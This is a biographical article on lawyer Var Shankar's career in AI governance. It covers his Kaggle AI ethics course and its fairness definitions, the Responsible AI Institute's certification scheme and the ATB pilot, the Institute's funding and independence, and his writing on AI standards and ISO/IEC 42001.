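# Var Shankar: legal and policy career and leadership of the Responsible AI Institute

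## From law practice to AI ethics

Var Shankar is a lawyer who works in AI governance, the laws, standards, internal rules and checks that organisations and governments use to direct how people build and use AI. From October 2023 to May 2024 he was executive director of the Responsible AI Institute, a member-funded non-profit formerly called AI Global. His career is notable mainly because the Institute made one of the early attempts to certify AI systems, meaning that an outside body would examine a system against written requirements and formally state that it met them. Shankar came to that work from corporate law, by way of a Canadian provincial government and a free online course.

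These are his posts, in rough order. "Undated" means that neither his employers' announcements nor his published profiles attach a year to the post.

| Post | Dates |
|---|---|
| Cravath, Swaine & Moore, New York: lawyer | undated |
| Clinton Global Initiative: role not stated | undated, and its place in the order is uncertain |
| Exchange Lab, Government of British Columbia | undated, but the COVID-19 response fell within it |
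| Kaggle: co-author of a course on AI ethics | 2021 |
| Responsible AI Institute: head of policy and delivery, then executive director | 2021 or early 2022 to May 2024 |
| Enzai, a software company: chief AI and privacy officer | hiring announced May 2024; end undated |
| Council on AI Governance: founder and chair | undated |
| Purdue University: lecturer | undated |

The Institute's announcements do not make it entirely clear when he started there. The Responsible AI Institute (2023) said he had led its policy, delivery and customer success team since March 2022, while the Responsible AI Institute (2024) thanked him for "nearly three years", which suggests he started in 2021. Information on the last two posts comes from short OECD and World Economic Forum profiles, both titled *Var Shankar*.

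### Education and law practice

Shankar holds a B.A. from Duke University and a law degree (J.D.) from Harvard Law School. The biographical note to his World Economic Forum article *This underestimated tool could make AI innovation safer* lists both degrees without dates. He worked on capital markets and banking matters at Cravath's New York office, and MIT Sloan Management Review lists the same two divisions. Capital-markets lawyers handle the sale of shares and bonds and draft the documents that describe them to investors. Banking lawyers negotiate loans. His profiles list no clients or deals.

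*Enzai announces major push into the US with senior hire* (Cluer, 2024) credits Shankar with more than ten years "at the intersection of law and technology", which would mean he started in 2014 or earlier. But this is Enzai's announcement of its own new hire, and the figure is probably overstated if it includes his years at Cravath, since none of his profiles connects that work with technology.

He also worked on the Clinton Global Initiative, a Clinton Foundation programme in which companies, governments and charities make public pledges on social problems. The Tech Policy Press profile *Var Shankar* describes this work in the same few words as his OECD and World Economic Forum profiles, and none gives dates or his duties.

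### Digital government in British Columbia

The best source for what Shankar did next is his April 2024 interview on Armilla AI's podcast, *People & AI*. Armilla AI was a partner of the Institute, and the host, Karthik Ramakrishnan, did not press him for job titles, dates or results. Shankar said that he had always been interested in law and technology, and that after practising in New York he "turned to public service" and joined the British Columbia government's Exchange Lab.

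The Lab is a shared workspace in Victoria, the provincial capital. According to the Government of British Columbia's *Visit the Exchange Lab*, the Digital Office of the Ministry of Citizens' Services runs the Lab, trains public servants, writes policy for digital projects, provides cloud services and reworks how the province buys from vendors. Other parts of government can join as resident partners. A partner team gets help with recruitment, training and space, builds a first working version of its service, and leaves once it can run the service on its own.

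Shankar said the aim was for a digital service to be as accessible and effective as the same service in person, and to work on any device and in any of several major languages. Much of this depended on digital identity. Residents who had a digital card on their phone, and had confirmed it in a short live session, could prove their identity to a government website. Without a system like this, people have to go to a counter for any service that requires proof of identity. Shankar said British Columbia already had the digital ID in place, so the credit for building it belongs to others.

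COVID-19 sped up the digital push. The government needed tools quickly, including for virtual education, and wanted people to reach its services through a single sign-on. Shankar said he worked where law, policy, technology, privacy and security risk met, which in practice meant buying tools quickly while keeping stakeholders on board. The Lab had worked on procurement before. The Government of British Columbia's *Exchange Lab Operations (Alpha)* credits its developer community with two procurement tools, Code with Us and Sprint with Us. Shankar did not say whether the pandemic purchases used either one.

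It is hard to judge how much he personally decided. In 2023 the Responsible AI Institute credited him with "leadership positions in industry and government" but named none of them. The government post may well be the one at the Exchange Lab, but the industry post remains unidentified.

### The Kaggle course

Shankar says his government experience and legal background led to an invitation to help develop an AI ethics course for Kaggle, an online community for data science and machine learning. He wrote it with Alexis Cook, a developer relations engineer at Google, and they published it in 2021. Class Central, a directory of online courses, lists five lessons in *Intro to AI Ethics*: an introduction, human-centred design, bias, fairness and model cards.

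A learner's notes, *Intro to AI Ethics Free Course Kaggle*, list the design lesson's six steps. Designers should understand what people need, ask whether AI adds anything to a solution, consider the harm it could do, prototype (starting with versions that use no AI), give people a way to challenge the system, and build in safety measures. Two of the steps allow designers to conclude that AI is the wrong tool. Students then apply the steps to several real-world scenarios.

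In the lesson on bias, students investigate a simple model that identifies toxic text and learn six ways in which bias gets into a system. Before anyone trains a model, the data may already reflect an unjust world (historical bias), poorly represent the people the model will serve (representation bias), or be less accurate for some groups than for others (measurement bias). A developer can also lump together groups that need separate treatment, or test the model on a population unlike the one it will serve. Deployment bias occurs when people use a model for a problem it was not meant to solve. The last lesson covers model cards, which are short public documents with nine sections on topics such as a model's intended use, training data and known limits.

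### Fairness by numbers

The fairness lesson is the most technical part of the course. It covers models that select people for something, such as a loan or a university place, and gives four definitions of a fair one:

- Demographic parity: each group's share of those selected matches its share of the applicants.
- Equal opportunity: of the people who ought to be selected, the model picks the same proportion in every group. Statisticians call this proportion the true positive rate.
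- Equal accuracy: the model is right equally often for each group.
- Group unaware: the model never sees which group a person belongs to. Developers must also remove stand-ins for the group, such as a postcode in a segregated city.

A small example modelled on the course shows how demographic parity and equal opportunity can conflict. Ten people from Group A and ten from Group B apply for a credit card. Eight from Group A and four from Group B would repay. Suppose the lender can tell who will repay and approves those twelve. Every good applicant in both groups gets a card, so equal opportunity holds. But the approval rates are 80% for Group A and 40% for Group B, so demographic parity fails.

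Now the lender keeps the total at twelve but approves six applicants from each group, which satisfies parity. In Group A, six of the eight good applicants, or 75%, get a card. In Group B, all four good applicants get one, along with two people who will not repay, so equal opportunity no longer holds. The lender could restore it while keeping parity only by perversely refusing one of Group B's four good applicants and approving three bad ones, which would bring the approval rate for good applicants to 75% in both groups.

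The course tells students that in practice nobody can optimise a model for more than one type of fairness, which is a stronger claim than the arithmetic supports. In the second scenario, the lender makes two mistakes in each group, so its decisions meet both equal accuracy and parity. Which definitions conflict depends on how much the groups differ in the outcome and how good the model is.

The exercise repeats the point on a larger scale, with made-up records of credit card applicants. Each record lists the applicant's income, number of children, car ownership, home ownership and group, with about half the applicants in Group A and half in Group B. Students first train a model that includes the group as an input, and find that for incomes from about 71,900 to 88,400 it approves Group B and refuses Group A. They then delete the group column and train a second model. The third model uses the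 second model's scores but has a separate pass mark for each group, very low for A (0.11) and very high for B (0.99).

| Model | Group A's share of approvals | Accuracy (A / B) | True positive rate (A / B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sees the group | 21.0% | 94.6% / 95.0% | 77.2% / 98.0% |
| Does not see the group | 31.7% | 93.6% / 91.7% | 93.2% / 86.2% |
| Separate pass marks | 52.0% | 79.7% / 79.0% | 100% / 63.6% |

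Deleting the column narrows the gap in approvals but reverses the gap in true positive rates, so that Group A now does better. The third model comes close to parity, but the exercise's counts imply that it approves about 10,100 people in Group A whom the data mark as bad risks and refuses roughly 10,500 good ones in Group B. This happens because Group B contains about three times as many applicants marked as good. Its members have higher incomes on average and more often own a home or a car.

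Whether that trade-off is worthwhile depends on why the groups differ. Dalhousie University's *M57*, a 2026 course module on algorithmic bias, recommends parity where the difference reflects past discrimination, and warns against it where the groups actually differ in the relevant outcome, as with a disease that is more common in one of them. A lender cannot tell from a table of approvals which case applies. Cook and Shankar leave the choice to a long conversation among everyone on the team, which is reasonable but offers little help if the team still disagrees afterward.

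### The data that companies do not have

Shankar came to the machine learning literature on fairness as a lawyer. He told Armilla AI that it used many of the terms he knew from law, but that its methods need a lot of data. Companies often lack this data, and where they have it, the law may limit how they can use it.

He gave no example, but the credit card exercise provides one. To calculate Group A's share of approvals in the table above, a lender must know each approved applicant's group. For the accuracy figures and true positive rates, it must also know whether each applicant deserved approval. The made-up records include both facts, but a real lender may never have asked about the group, and it does not find out whether the people it turned away would have repaid.

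There is also a legal barrier. The US Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974, as summarised in teaching slides from the University of Edinburgh, bars the use of race, colour, national origin, gender, religion and several other traits in credit scoring. A lender that set separate pass marks by race, as the third model does for its two invented groups, would be using a barred trait. The ban on scoring by a trait does not in itself prohibit checking the results by that trait afterwards. But somebody has to hold the data to do that check, and Shankar's point still applies to any firm that does not.

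Shankar said in the same interview that a law degree is now only "table stakes" for a lawyer who advises companies. He said the lawyer also needs a good technical team and has to understand how an organisation collects data, what the security risks are and which design choices make it easier to comply later. The course led him to contact Ashley Casovan, then the Institute's executive director, who had earlier developed the Canadian government's directive on automated decision-making. He later joined the Institute full time.

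### Standards, certificates and soft law

The Institute's work depends on a few terms that are easy to confuse. A *standard* is a published set of agreed requirements or definitions, usually written by a recognised standards body. A food safety standard for a soup company, for example, might cover cooking temperatures, cleaning and record-keeping. *Conformity assessment* means checking the company's factory against those requirements, which its own staff can do.

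In *certification*, an independent body inspects the factory and formally states that it meets the requirements, following a written set of rules and procedures called the certification scheme. Trust in the certifier usually rests on *accreditation*, in which an official body examines the certifier, rather than the factory's soup, and recognises it as competent.

*Soft law* covers rules that shape what people do without being legally binding in themselves. A hygiene statute with fines is hard law, while a voluntary food standard and a certificate for meeting it are soft law, though they can matter a great deal if supermarkets refuse to stock soup without the certificate. In the 2024 interview, Shankar said that existing law already applies to AI systems and that new statutes such as the EU's AI Act add to it. He used the term "soft law" for international standards, codes of conduct and the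 Institute's own certification programme.

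## Work at the Responsible AI Institute, 2022 to 2024

The Responsible AI Institute is a small non-profit in Austin, Texas. Its founder and chairman, Manoj Saxena, ran IBM's Watson software division from 2011 to 2014, according to MultimodalAI's *Manoj Saxena*. When the Institute hired a president from IBM, it gave 2017 as its founding year and named its founding organisations as the University of Texas at Austin, the insurers USAA and Anthem, the software company CognitiveScale and the Saxena Foundation. Later announcements give 2016. Cause IQ's *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Institute*, a profile that draws on tax records, gives 2019, which is probably when the Institute became a legal entity.

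Companies pay for most of the Institute's work. In the Cybersecurity Law Report's *First Independent Certification of Responsible AI Launches* (2023), Alyssa Lefaivre Škopac, then director of partnerships, said the Institute had five full-time staff and no current funding from grants or government, though Cause IQ lists one undated grant of $90,000. The Institute had 18 corporate members that spring. Its members in 2023 included Amazon Web Services, Boston Consulting Group and the Canadian bank ATB Financial. Siviq, a site with data on US non-profits, republishes tax filings that show how much the Institute came to depend on these companies.

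| Year to August | Revenue | Membership dues | Service contracts | Dues as share of revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | $1,163,338 | $325,350 | $836,623 | 28% |
| 2023 | $1,137,119 | $911,570 | $133,471 | 80% |
| 2024 | $1,743,850 | $1,548,984 | $112,042 | 89% |

Some of the shift may just be relabelling. Lefaivre Škopac said that some membership levels included an assessment, so a company that once paid for one under a service contract may later have paid for it through dues.

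### Shankar's two posts

Shankar led policy, delivery and customer success at the Responsible AI Institute from March 2022, which put him in charge of its dealings with the companies that used it. On 12 October 2023 the Institute announced that he would succeed Ashley Casovan as executive director. Casovan moved to the governing board and Saxena remained chairman. Shankar said he planned to get more large organisations to adopt the Institute's assessments and tools.

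He held the post for about seven months. Armilla AI published an interview with him as executive director on 12 April 2024, and Enzai announced on 14 May that it had hired him, so he probably left between those dates. Enzai's announcement gives no exact date or reason for his departure. The tax filing for that year, also on Siviq, does not list Shankar as an officer, so it cannot be used to date his departure.

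The dates also limit how much of the certification scheme could be Shankar's work. The Institute published the scheme's rules in June 2022, three months after he took the first post and more than a year before he took the second. Casovan was in charge at the time, though Shankar may have helped write the rules.

### Three assessments

The Institute offered three assessments, each a structured set of questions. The organisational assessment looks at a whole company under five headings: policy and governance, strategy and leadership, people and training, documentation of AI systems, and procurement. The supplier assessment applies the same headings to a vendor, mainly to benefit the vendor's customers. Neither assessment leads to a certificate.

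The system assessment covers one AI system in one use, such as screening job applicants, and is the basis for certification. Lefaivre Škopac compared the Institute to the Green Building Council, which rates individual buildings rather than the companies that own them.

In the 2024 interview with Armilla AI, Shankar said the Institute had mapped all three to the main laws and standards, naming the EU's AI Act and ISO/IEC 42001, the international standard for how an organisation manages its AI. He also said all the Institute's materials "very closely" followed the AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary framework that the US standards agency NIST published in January 2023.

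The Responsible AI Institute's *Responsible AI Certification Program Scheme Document (Sample)* (2022) illustrates what mapping involves. Each question has a rationale that cites laws and standards. One question covers how much human support the system has, and its rationale cites Article 14 of the proposed AI Act, on human oversight of high-risk systems. Another covers whether the people affected can learn the reasons for an outcome, and its rationale cites the draft NIST framework on transparency.

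The mapping matches topics, so a good score would not in itself put a company in compliance with the AI Act. Mills, Casovan and Shankar point out in *Navigating Organizational AI Governance* (2023) that people often mistake the NIST framework for a standard, when it contains nothing to comply with. The ISO mapping was fairly new when Shankar described it. A year earlier, Lefaivre Škopac had said the Institute was still looking at how to align the organisational and supplier assessments with ISO/IEC 42001.

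### From self-assessment to certificate

Shankar described certification as an optional last stage. A company could run the system assessment internally, deal with the risks it found and file the result away. It might want a certificate if the system would have many users, or if it was an early product and the company wanted to reassure investors, government or consumers. The detailed rules are in the Responsible AI Institute's *The Responsible AI Certification Program Guidebook* (2022). Together with Shankar's account, they give roughly this sequence:

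1. The company assesses its own system and reduces the risks that turn up.
2. The Institute compares the system with known harms and adds or removes questions to suit it.
3. The company shows that it has the necessary documents. If it does not, the formal process stops here.
4. An outside auditor, whom the company hires, asks every question and requires a document to support each answer.
5. The auditor scores the answers, and the score decides whether the system passes and at what level.
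6. The auditor normally returns every year, and the new score replaces the old one.

The Institute groups the questions into six dimensions: system operations, explainability and interpretability, accountability, consumer protection, bias and fairness, and robustness. An answer earns 0 ("needs improvement"), 1 ("satisfactory"), 3 ("good") or 5 ("excellent"). To pass, a system needs at least half the available points in every dimension. Its total score then determines its level: certified from 50%, silver from 60%, gold from 70% and platinum from 80%.

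The labels are odd, because on five-point questions a system rated "satisfactory" throughout would score 20% and fail, while one rated "good" throughout would get silver. A more serious weakness is that the 50% minimum applies only to whole dimensions. The bias and fairness dimension combines staff training, testing and measures against bias, so a system with poor testing might still pass if it scored well on the other two.

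Some questions also award points for having a procedure, regardless of how well it works. A "yes" to the question about explaining outcomes earns three points, whether or not anyone understands the explanation.

### Illustration: a car-loan model

The lender and all the scores in this example are invented, but the rules and the three questions are the Institute's. (It wrote the sample questions with hiring systems in mind.)

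A credit union uses a vendor's model to approve or refuse car loans. Its staff first assess the system themselves. They give it three points out of five because the model comes from a third party but can be modified, one out of five because most aspects of the system have some human support, and zero out of three because refused applicants get no reasons. After the remaining questions, the totals are as follows.

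| Dimension | First internal score | After changes |
|---|---|---|
| System operations | 48 of 80 (60%) | 50 of 80 (62.5%) |
| Explainability and interpretability | 24 of 60 (40%) | 39 of 60 (65%) |
| Accountability | 30 of 50 (60%) | 30 of 50 (60%) |
| Consumer protection | 36 of 60 (60%) | 36 of 60 (60%) |
| Bias and fairness | 20 of 50 (40%) | 30 of 50 (60%) |
| Robustness | 35 of 50 (70%) | 35 of 50 (70%) |
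| Total | 193 of 350 (55%) | 220 of 350 (63%) |

The first total would be enough for the lowest level, but the model would fail because two dimensions are below 50%. The credit union then gives loan officers some part in every stage (two more points). Letters to refused applicants now give reasons (three points). They also mention that a model was involved and explain how to appeal (twelve points together). Staff start to test approval and error rates for different groups, and train colleagues to read the results (ten points). Those tests require data on which groups applicants belong to, the difficulty Shankar had noticed in the fairness literature.

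The outside auditor then finds that the appeals procedure is documented but that nobody is assigned to decide appeals. The auditor cuts the score for that answer from five points to three. The total drops to 218, or 62%, and the model receives a silver certificate.

The credit union may put the logo on its website if it says which system the certificate covers and that its other AI is not certified. If the model falls below the minimum at the next annual review, the certificate lapses for at least six months. A finding by a government regulator that links the model to illegal or harmful activity would also suspend the certificate.

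### The ATB pilot

The scheme's main public test was a pilot by the Standards Council of Canada, which accredits certifiers in Canada. The Institute announced the pilot in May 2022 in *RAI Institute and Standards Council of Canada Launch First AI Certification Pilot* (2022). The pilot's subject was ATB Financial, which has nearly 800,000 clients. The Council's *AI accreditation pilot lessons learned report* (2024) names Shankar, Casovan and the analyst Benjamin Faveri as the Institute's main contributors.

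In one half of the pilot, the accounting firm EY checked ATB's management of its AI against a draft of ISO/IEC 42001. In the other, the Institute applied its own scheme to Next Best Conversation, a system that suggests what ATB's staff should discuss with a customer. The Institute tailored the questions, reviewed ATB's answers and documents, and then scored them. Fairly AI, a compliance software company, helped test the controls that needed more expertise.

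The Responsible AI Institute's *Responsible AI Certification Scheme Successfully Piloted with SCC, ATB and FAIRLY AI* reports that the system received a "provisional" certificate. The pilot also led the Institute to change or remove about five of roughly 100 questions. This was a modest correction, but ATB was an easy case because the system was low-risk and the bank already had staff and procedures for checking its models. The Standards Council wanted to see whether the lessons would hold for other systems, sectors and organisations.

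In spring 2023, during the pilot, the Cybersecurity Law Report wrote that EY was using the Institute's scheme to assess ATB's automated lending, and that the Standards Council would probably approve the scheme by that summer. The Standards Council's later report is the better source, since the Council ran the pilot and wrote the report afterwards. The Council described EY assessing only ATB's management of AI and the Institute assessing a recommender system, and did not mention lending. The plan may have changed during the pilot.

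Accreditation did not happen on that schedule either. In June 2022 the Institute said it was going through the Standards Council's process for scheme owners. In September 2024, four months after Shankar joined Enzai, the Standards Council said its next step was a programme to accredit bodies that certify to ISO/IEC 42001, but it did not announce approval of the Institute's scheme.

### How independent was the scheme?

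One concern is that the Institute's members pay for it, help to write its scheme and may want certificates from it. If the 18 members had shared the dues equally in the year to August 2023, each would have paid about $51,000, or more than 4% of the Institute's revenue, so losing one unhappy member would have noticeably reduced its income.

Shankar answered in the 2024 interview that "somebody else who's not the institute" would deliver the certification. This design is reasonable because an auditor with its own reputation to protect has less reason to pass a weak system when its owner is a member of the institute. Members may also want a strict standard, since a certification that everyone can get is worth little to them.

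But the separation was incomplete even in the 2022 rules, under which the Institute trains and accredits the auditors and decides disputes that a company and its auditor cannot settle. Changes to the questions go to a council of the executive director and 10 to 15 people from industry, academia and civil society. Using outside auditors does not fix questions that are too lenient. The 2023 plan would have helped with one of these problems by requiring certifiers to meet ISO 17065, an international standard for bodies that certify products.

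Cathy Cobey, one of EY's two main contributors to the pilot, had also joined the Institute's advisory board, according to the Institute's *AI Global Launches Responsible AI Certification Beta, Announces Rebranding*. The Cybersecurity Law Report expected EY to license the scheme. Saxena also founded the AI company Trustwise, and the Institute's filing for the year to August 2023, on Siviq, discloses a $14,400 payment to Trustwise for services, a sum too small to mean much.

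The pilot is stronger evidence than any of this. The Standards Council notes that the Institute had no formal auditor, so the Institute's own team scored the system and issued the provisional certificate. ATB was a paying member, and the Institute says it had helped the bank build its responsible AI practice. But the Standards Council supervised the trial, and the rules barred the Institute from coaching ATB during it. Still, the safeguard Shankar relied on was missing from the one certification with a named recipient, so it remained untested when he left.

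### Before, during and after his directorship

The assessments, the certification rules and the start of the pilot date from Casovan's time as executive director, though Shankar worked on the pilot in his earlier post. The Institute's account of the ATB certificate is undated, and it is unclear from it whether Casovan or Shankar was in charge when the certificate was issued.

The clearest product of his own term is the RAISE Benchmarks, which the Responsible AI Institute launched on 7 December 2023. They are narrower than the certification scheme: one deals with a company's AI policy, for example, and another with whether a vendor's practices match its customer's values. The OECD's *Catalogue of Tools & Metrics for Trustworthy AI* listed the first three as in private preview, with release to all members planned for the second quarter of 2024, the quarter in which he left. A template for company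 AI policies, which he had mentioned in the April interview, also came out that quarter.

The Institute's revenue rose by 53% in the year to August 2024. Shankar was in charge for about seven of those months, but interest in AI governance was growing anyway. Lefaivre Škopac had said in spring 2023 that the Institute could not keep up with demand.

After he left, the Institute moved towards testing and badges. In February 2025 it announced a change of strategy in response to AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with little supervision, and promised AI-driven tools, training, and new verification and badging programmes. In 2026 it opened the TrustX Assurance Lab, which tests whether agents stay within set limits, and started a similar initiative for finance. The software company Blackbaud earned badges for its generative, machine learning and agentic AI. The badges seem to serve at least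 part of the purpose that the certificates did in 2022. AI Magazine's *Top 10* (2026) describes the Institute's work as assessments, assurance programmes and governance frameworks, and does not mention certification.

### Advice to companies

Much of Shankar's work was advising companies that had not yet reached certification. He wrote the 2023 paper with Casovan and Steve Mills of Boston Consulting Group, a member of the Institute. The paper sorts the available instruments into principles, frameworks, laws, voluntary guidelines, standards and a company's own rules. As first steps, it recommends that a company form a committee of senior leaders, have it write principles and policies, and connect it to existing bodies such as the risk committee. The company should then sort its AI uses by risk and examine the riskiest more closely.

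In the third step, Mills and colleagues usefully warn against creating a "shadow risk function", a second risk department that duplicates the first. They also estimate that companies need two to three years to reach the highest level of maturity. They attribute this estimate to their own research but give no data, and both their organisations stood to gain if readers started early and got help.

As a member of an MIT Sloan Management Review panel, Shankar disagreed that organisations were expanding their risk management enough to deal with AI. He was not surprised that most were falling short, because they had to plan for the long term while reacting quickly, train all their employees to think critically about AI risks, and follow new standards "without getting lost in overlapping requirements and controls". Shankar talked to many companies, but he offered no figures to support this judgement.

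He was more specific in the 2024 interview, where he named three common problems. The first is that companies often do not know where their AI risk comes from. Employees may use public chatbots without permission, and software that a company bought years ago may gain AI features. Companies also buy AI deliberately or build it themselves. He recommended finding all these entry points, bringing together the people who check each of them, and agreeing on common warning signs. Otherwise a company may scrutinise a new purchase and miss a riskier feature in a product it already has.

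The ATB pilot supports his view. EY and ATB found it hardest to make sure they had listed all of the bank's AI models, including those from vendors and those inside ordinary business software. If a bank with an established model-risk team struggles with this, most companies probably will too.

The second problem was training. Shankar recommended groups in which staff regularly discuss new tools and research, in addition to formal courses. The third was the pace of change, for which he suggested a small central office that follows developments and explains them to everyone else. He also told companies to start with their two or three largest uses of AI and get the basics right, such as good data and independent internal review. In InformationWeek's *Nonprofit Launches Tools to Boost Responsible AI*, he said that everyone in a company should take part in AI development, and that good records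 would then require some automation.

His warning about overlapping requirements also applies to the Institute's own scheme, which gave companies about a hundred more questions to answer. The 2023 paper presents certification as the solution, with one review that draws on all the relevant standards. ATB, which went through both halves of the pilot, found it hard to tell the Institute's requirements from those of ISO/IEC 42001, but it also saw ways to meet several of them at once.

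## Publications and advisory work on AI standards and certification

Shankar argued publicly for AI certification between 2022 and 2024, while the Institute was trying to build a market for it. His position changed little. He wanted governments to pass laws on AI and independent certifiers to help apply those laws by checking AI systems against international standards.

### The 2022 article

In *This underestimated tool could make AI innovation safer*, Shankar and Ashley Casovan argued that certification should be a critical part of any regulatory approach to AI. The World Economic Forum's *Ashley Casovan* page dates the article to 5 August 2022, two months after the Institute released its own certification rules. They said that for a certification programme to carry authority, subject experts should write it, independent third parties should deliver it, and it should leave an auditable trail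 so that others can check how the certifier reached its decision.

Much of their argument rests on the "pacing problem": AI advances faster than society can regulate it. Regulation is also harder because AI has so many uses. They contrast a chatbot for health insurance enrolment with a self-driving car, and a single law can hardly spell out good practice for both. A certifier can work out what a general rule means for each product and can revise its questions faster than a parliament can amend a statute.

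But certifiers also have to keep up with changes in AI. Peter Cihon, a researcher whom Shankar later quoted, and his co-authors offer a partial solution. According to the Montreal AI Ethics Institute's summary of their work, a certification programme can stay relevant if it concentrates on human and institutional factors, such as the roles of managers and employees, which change slowly. But buyers then learn less about the AI system itself.

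Shankar and Casovan also wrote that certification had successfully supplemented legislation in other fields, and that a certified organisation could prove its system complied with regulations. Both claims are somewhat optimistic. In 2022, AI certifiers had no finished international standard for AI management to check against. Regulators and courts decide whether a company has obeyed the law, so a certificate is at most good evidence of compliance.

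### The essay with Philip Dawson

Shankar's fullest case for AI standards and certification is *AI Standards and Certification Programmes in a Competitive Global Landscape* (2024), an essay written with Dawson for the Observer Research Foundation, an Indian think tank. It answers four objections to standards and certification on democratic grounds. Shankar and Dawson attribute these objections to "some commentators" without naming any, so it is hard to check whether they chose the strongest versions.

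The copy on Armilla's website says the foundation published the essay on 30 January 2024, but Shankar and Dawson wrote it in the last two months of 2023. They mention a White House order of 30 October 2023 and say that the NIST framework, released in January 2023, came out "in January". Armilla's copy is itself dated 30 January 2024, so the foundation may have published the essay somewhat earlier. The biographical note lists Shankar as director of policy, although the Responsible AI Institute had made him executive director on 12 October 2023.

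Shankar and Dawson argue that policymakers should use standards and certification, which are mostly voluntary, to support legislation. They are responding to critics who fear that such measures distract politicians from passing laws. A fair lending law, for instance, could leave a standard to define what lenders must measure, or could require certification only for the riskiest uses. They also want governments to fund research into testing methods, especially for the most advanced systems, because certifiers need tests that work.

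The reply shows that standards and laws can work together, but the essay has little evidence about what politicians will do when a voluntary option is available, which is the critics' worry. Its best example is the EU, which was relying on standards to fill in the details of a binding law. Shankar and Dawson also welcomed the voluntary testing commitments that the White House had announced with seven AI companies, but this example is weaker because the US had no general AI law for those commitments to support.

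Shankar and Dawson concede most of the objection about large companies. Multinationals have the technical knowledge, time and money to help write standards, and smaller organisations often do not. Shankar and Dawson want governments to fund participation by small businesses, indigenous groups, researchers and activists, and to pay for pilots and guidance that help smaller organisations adopt the standards.

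Funding would help, but they do not say how much is needed or who would choose the recipients. They also do not explain how an activist with a travel grant would match a company whose engineers work on standards full time. The Canadian pilot that Shankar worked on offers little guidance here, since its subject was a large bank.

Organisations in the US, the EU and China default to different AI standards, and small companies struggle to keep track of them. Shankar and Dawson want each democratic government to say publicly, including in its purchasing documents, which standards and certificates it considers important. A small software vendor hoping to sell to a ministry would then know which standard to read first.

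This is the most practical of their replies, and it probably works within one country. It helps less across borders, because governments may endorse different standards. The authors expect public signals to align democracies but do not explain why a government would give up its preferred standard.

They also point to "innovative companies", including Armilla and other Institute members, that build tools for following standards. The author note describes Dawson only as a lawyer and policy adviser, but he also worked at Armilla. An April 2024 report on certification lists him under the company's name, and Shankar told Armilla's podcast host that Dawson was "on your team". The praise for Armilla is therefore weak evidence, though the advice to governments does not depend on it.

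Critics doubt that international standards can reflect democratic values while China works to shape them. Shankar and Dawson describe reports that the Chinese government places sympathetic people in key standards posts, funds delegates from companies such as Huawei, and sometimes requires Chinese organisations to vote as a bloc. They reply that standard-setting has always been political, and warn that overreacting could split the global AI economy and drive away engineers who collaborate across borders. They want democracies to put more effort into standard-setting, involve emerging-market democracies such as India, monitor what China does and cooperate with it where useful.

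They are right that withdrawal would only leave China with more influence. Their point about politics is less convincing. They cite the US preference for business-led standards and the EU preference for public-private partnerships, but neither is much like a government telling delegates how to vote. They also give no example of an AI standard that China changed for the worse, so the size of the problem is unclear.

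### The Certification Working Group

Shankar and Dawson admit in their essay that soft law does not remove the need for hard choices about what AI rules should achieve. Hadfield, Arai and colleagues (2024) address that problem first in *Artificial Intelligence Certification*. Their report, dated 2 April 2024, comes from the Certification Working Group, which the Institute launched with the World Economic Forum and the University of Toronto's Schwartz Reisman Institute for Technology and Society. Shankar, Casovan and Dawson are among the 19 contributors, and the report does not attribute passages to individuals.

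From 2021 the group did research and held interviews and small-group conversations with academics, AI developers, large technology companies and start-ups that sell AI governance tools. The report contains no interview count or survey data, so its findings are best read as informed opinion. Some of those people had a commercial interest in certification, since EY and Armilla sell audits or verification. The group also started with the belief that certification was worthwhile. When its founders launched their certification initiative, Gillian Hadfield, who then directed the Schwartz Reisman Institute, called the need for such a programme "imperative", according to the Responsible AI Institute.

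The group's main finding is that nobody had decided what AI certification is for. Early drafts of the management standards deliberately left the meaning of "responsible" AI open, while other documents defined it in detail, but not necessarily in the way governments or the public wanted. A developer could choose among more than 170 ethical frameworks. Governments have the authority to settle the matter, but they had too few people who understood both AI and certification.

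Demand was also weak, which created a circular problem. Certifiers will not pay to develop schemes and train auditors unless they expect customers. AI companies will not prepare for audits unless buyers ask for certificates, and buyers have little reason to ask while few certifiers offer them. The group was also unsure whether the coming standards would work for AI. Traditional product certification suits things that stay the same, but an AI model may change after the audit, its data may drift, and its answers are often probabilities.

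The report makes four recommendations:

1. Governments should set the objectives for certification and hire people who understand it.
2. Governments and other large buyers should create demand, by requiring certificates for high-risk uses or by favouring certified systems when they buy. The group thought that even informal notice of a rule one or two years away would help.
3. Everyone involved should finish the basic documents, make clear which frameworks are suitable for conformity assessment, and develop joint certificates that cover both a company's management and a specific product.
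4. They should then move quickly on research, give independent researchers access to data, and agree who is responsible for what when several companies supply parts of one system. NIST published a similar map for cloud computing in 2011.

The first recommendation answers the worry about large companies better than the funding Shankar and Dawson proposed. If legislatures settle the aims, it matters less who dominates the technical committees. But this is only a partial answer, because technical definitions also involve choices about values. For example, a legislature could require fair lending and still leave a committee to choose between demographic parity and equal opportunity, two of the conflicting definitions in Shankar's Kaggle course.

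### ISO/IEC 42001 and the G7 code

The group recommended that certifiers examine a company's processes, impact assessments and continuing checks while researchers work on the technical problems. ISO/IEC 42001 suits that approach. ISO describes it as the first international standard for an AI management system, which is the set of policies, roles and procedures an organisation uses to direct its AI. Any organisation that develops, provides or uses AI can adopt the standard.

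A recruitment agency that uses AI to rank job applicants and wants a certificate would have to follow the steps Davies lists in *ISO standard offers AI Management System template*. The agency would define its role and decide which systems to cover. Its leaders would adopt an AI policy and assign responsibilities. Staff would assess the risks and the effects on applicants and society, including foreseeable misuse, such as a client rejecting everyone ranked below tenth without reading their applications.

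The agency then trains its staff, deals with the risks, records the results, audits itself and corrects the problems it finds. It also goes through a list of controls covering areas such as data and suppliers, and justifies including or leaving out each one.

Davies calls the standard "light on detail" and notes that it has no guiding principles for using AI. Two agencies with very different tolerances for bad rankings could therefore both earn a certificate. He also warns that following the standard is no substitute for complying with local law.

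In the April 2024 interview with Armilla AI, Shankar said he was "really bullish" on both ISO/IEC 42001 and the G7 code of conduct, which applies to developers of the most advanced AI systems. *Enhancements and next steps for the G7 Hiroshima AI Process* (Habuka and Socol de la Osa, 2025) describes the code as the flagship document of the G7's joint work on AI governance. Shankar liked that the US, Japan and several EU countries backed the code, and thought it indicated what best practice for very advanced systems might look like.

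He valued ISO/IEC 42001 for being "even more global", since China also takes part in ISO. He expected the two documents to be the "glue" between companies' internal processes and the demands of different governments. A company could use one set of processes to report under the EU's AI Act and under American, Canadian and British rules. This is plausible because regulators tend to ask for similar records, such as risk assessments and lists of systems.

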